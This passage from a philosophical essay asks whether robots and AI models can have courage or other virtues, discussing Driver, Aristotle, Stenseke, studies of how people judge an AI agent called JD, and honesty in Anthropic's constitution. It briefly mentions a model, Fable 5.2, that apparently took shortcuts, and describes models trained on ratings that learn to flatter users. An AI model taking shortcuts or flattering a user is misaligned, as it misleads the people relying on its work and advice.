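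On the common view that courage requires mastering fear, adding a fear-like state to a robot makes it courageous, but on Driver's view it makes it a worse rescuer. If the common view were right, a firefighter could make herself more courageous by taking a pill that terrified her before every fire. That seems wrong, so we probably admire people for what they are willing to risk and why, and admire their mastery of fear mainly as evidence of this.

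The example doesn't settle whether Robot 2 has anything to lose. Its 30 might stand for something it wants, or for its owner's repair bill. If it stands for the repair bill, Robot 2 would be no more courageous than a delivery van whose satnav factors in the cost of petrol.

### Whether a machine could have virtues

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp (2022) argue that current and near-future robots can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous. They think virtue requires doing the right actions with the right feelings and in the right way. Robots don't meet the requirement about feelings, but Constantinescu and Crisp set it aside because critics could call it a biased human standard. They argue that robots would fail to be virtuous even without it.

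They accept that machines might soon meet Aristotle's first two conditions, knowledge and choosing an act for its own sake. But they think machines can't have a settled character, which we can judge only by looking at a whole life. They also think a machine reaches its decisions by mathematical calculation, whereas a virtuous person has made good reasons part of her way of living. Finally, virtue requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, which people gain through experience and can't reduce to rules.

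The point about calculation is weak because how an agent's smallest parts work doesn't tell us whether the whole agent responds to reasons. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, notes that a neuron also follows a simple rule, either firing or not, but a brain of about 86 billion neurons can do much more than follow simple rules. The argument about practical wisdom is also weaker than it was, because current AI models deal with many situations that no one wrote rules for.

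The argument about character is better, because Fable 5.2 doesn't seem to have had a settled disposition to avoid shortcuts. But another model might be more consistent. People are inconsistent too, so requiring a lifetime without lapses would exclude most of them.

Stenseke is more hopeful and sets out how engineers might build machines with virtues. He doesn't try to give them human consciousness or feelings. His design has three main ideas:

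- A virtue is a disposition, which he describes by what it does.
- The machine develops its dispositions by learning from particular cases, using artificial neural networks, and not from a list of rules.
- A reward based on *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing, guides the learning. If designers define flourishing as an increase in some moral good, the virtues are whatever traits help the machine to increase it.

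The right virtues depend on the machine's job, so a companion robot for elderly people would need different ones from a self-driving car. They also depend on its other abilities, because a robot that can't swim can't save a drowning man however good its dispositions are. Stenseke says that a robot lifeguard with the right disposition would save someone because it was courageous, not because it had worked through a decision procedure.

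This design is closer to Driver than to Aristotle because it identifies virtues by the good they produce. A machine trained with rewards doesn't necessarily act for the reward, though an Aristotelian might object that it does. Parents praise children for sharing, and many of those children later share when they expect no praise. Stenseke describes a courageous agent as one that puts itself at risk for another, but if the robot lifeguard is waterproof and can't drown, it takes no risk when it rescues a swimmer. It might be an excellent lifeguard, but its virtue would be something like reliability rather than courage.

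### Whether people attribute courage to AI

Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial virtue*, tested whether people will attribute virtues and vices to AI. They wrote 15 short stories about an agent called JD, three for each of five areas: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. JD was either a human or an AI and behaved either well or badly, which made 60 versions. Participants judged how virtuous or vicious JD was.

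The three stories about fear are the closest to a test of courage. In one, JD edits articles for a news website and discovers that many of them are made up. The boss threatens to replace JD if this gets out, and JD either tells another website or keeps quiet. In another, JD leads a police team and either raids a building at once to save people from a gunman, at great risk to JD and the team, or chooses the safer course and lets more people die. In the third, a military commander faces a similar choice.

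Participants attributed both virtues and vices to the AI, but less strongly than to the human. This would make sense if they thought an AI has less to lose. A human editor who loses his job may be unable to pay his rent, whereas the story gives no reason why an AI program would mind being replaced. In the police and military stories, the rest of JD's team is also in danger, so a participant could admire the decision for its results and not for any risk JD took.

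Shank, North and colleagues (2021), in *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for an explanation in two further experiments, with 613 and 584 participants, and again found weaker judgements about AI. People's beliefs about whether JD had feelings and sensations explained more of the difference than their beliefs about whether JD could intend and act. The pattern is statistical, so it doesn't prove that doubts about feelings caused the weaker judgements, but it suggests that ordinary people lean towards Aristotle rather than Driver here.

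People think that AI feels very little. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated a robot dog called Jennie highest among the AIs for capacity to experience, but still far below an ant. They were more willing to regard AI systems as moral agents than to credit them with minds. Someone with these views might say that a robot was right to enter a burning house but hesitate to call it brave.

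### Courage in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It says that seeking the truth can take courage, and its examples include disagreeing with experts and saying things people may not want to hear. The constitution presents this as an aim for Claude's character and does not claim that Claude has the virtue.

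This kind of courage involves no physical danger, so it may suit a language model better than the burning house example does. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his hopeless plan to put his savings into a restaurant. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and people tend to like praise, so the model may have learned a tendency to flatter him. If it tells him the truth anyway because it judges that his savings matter more than his approval, it has overcome that tendency for a worthwhile end.

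Even so, it is hard to say what the model would lose if the man were annoyed, whereas a friend who told him the same thing might lose the friendship. The model may lose nothing it cares about, in which case "honest" would describe it better than "courageous". Researchers could at least test its constancy by checking whether it gives the same verdict when the man says that he has already signed the lease, that his late father wrote the plan, or that he will be rating the answer.
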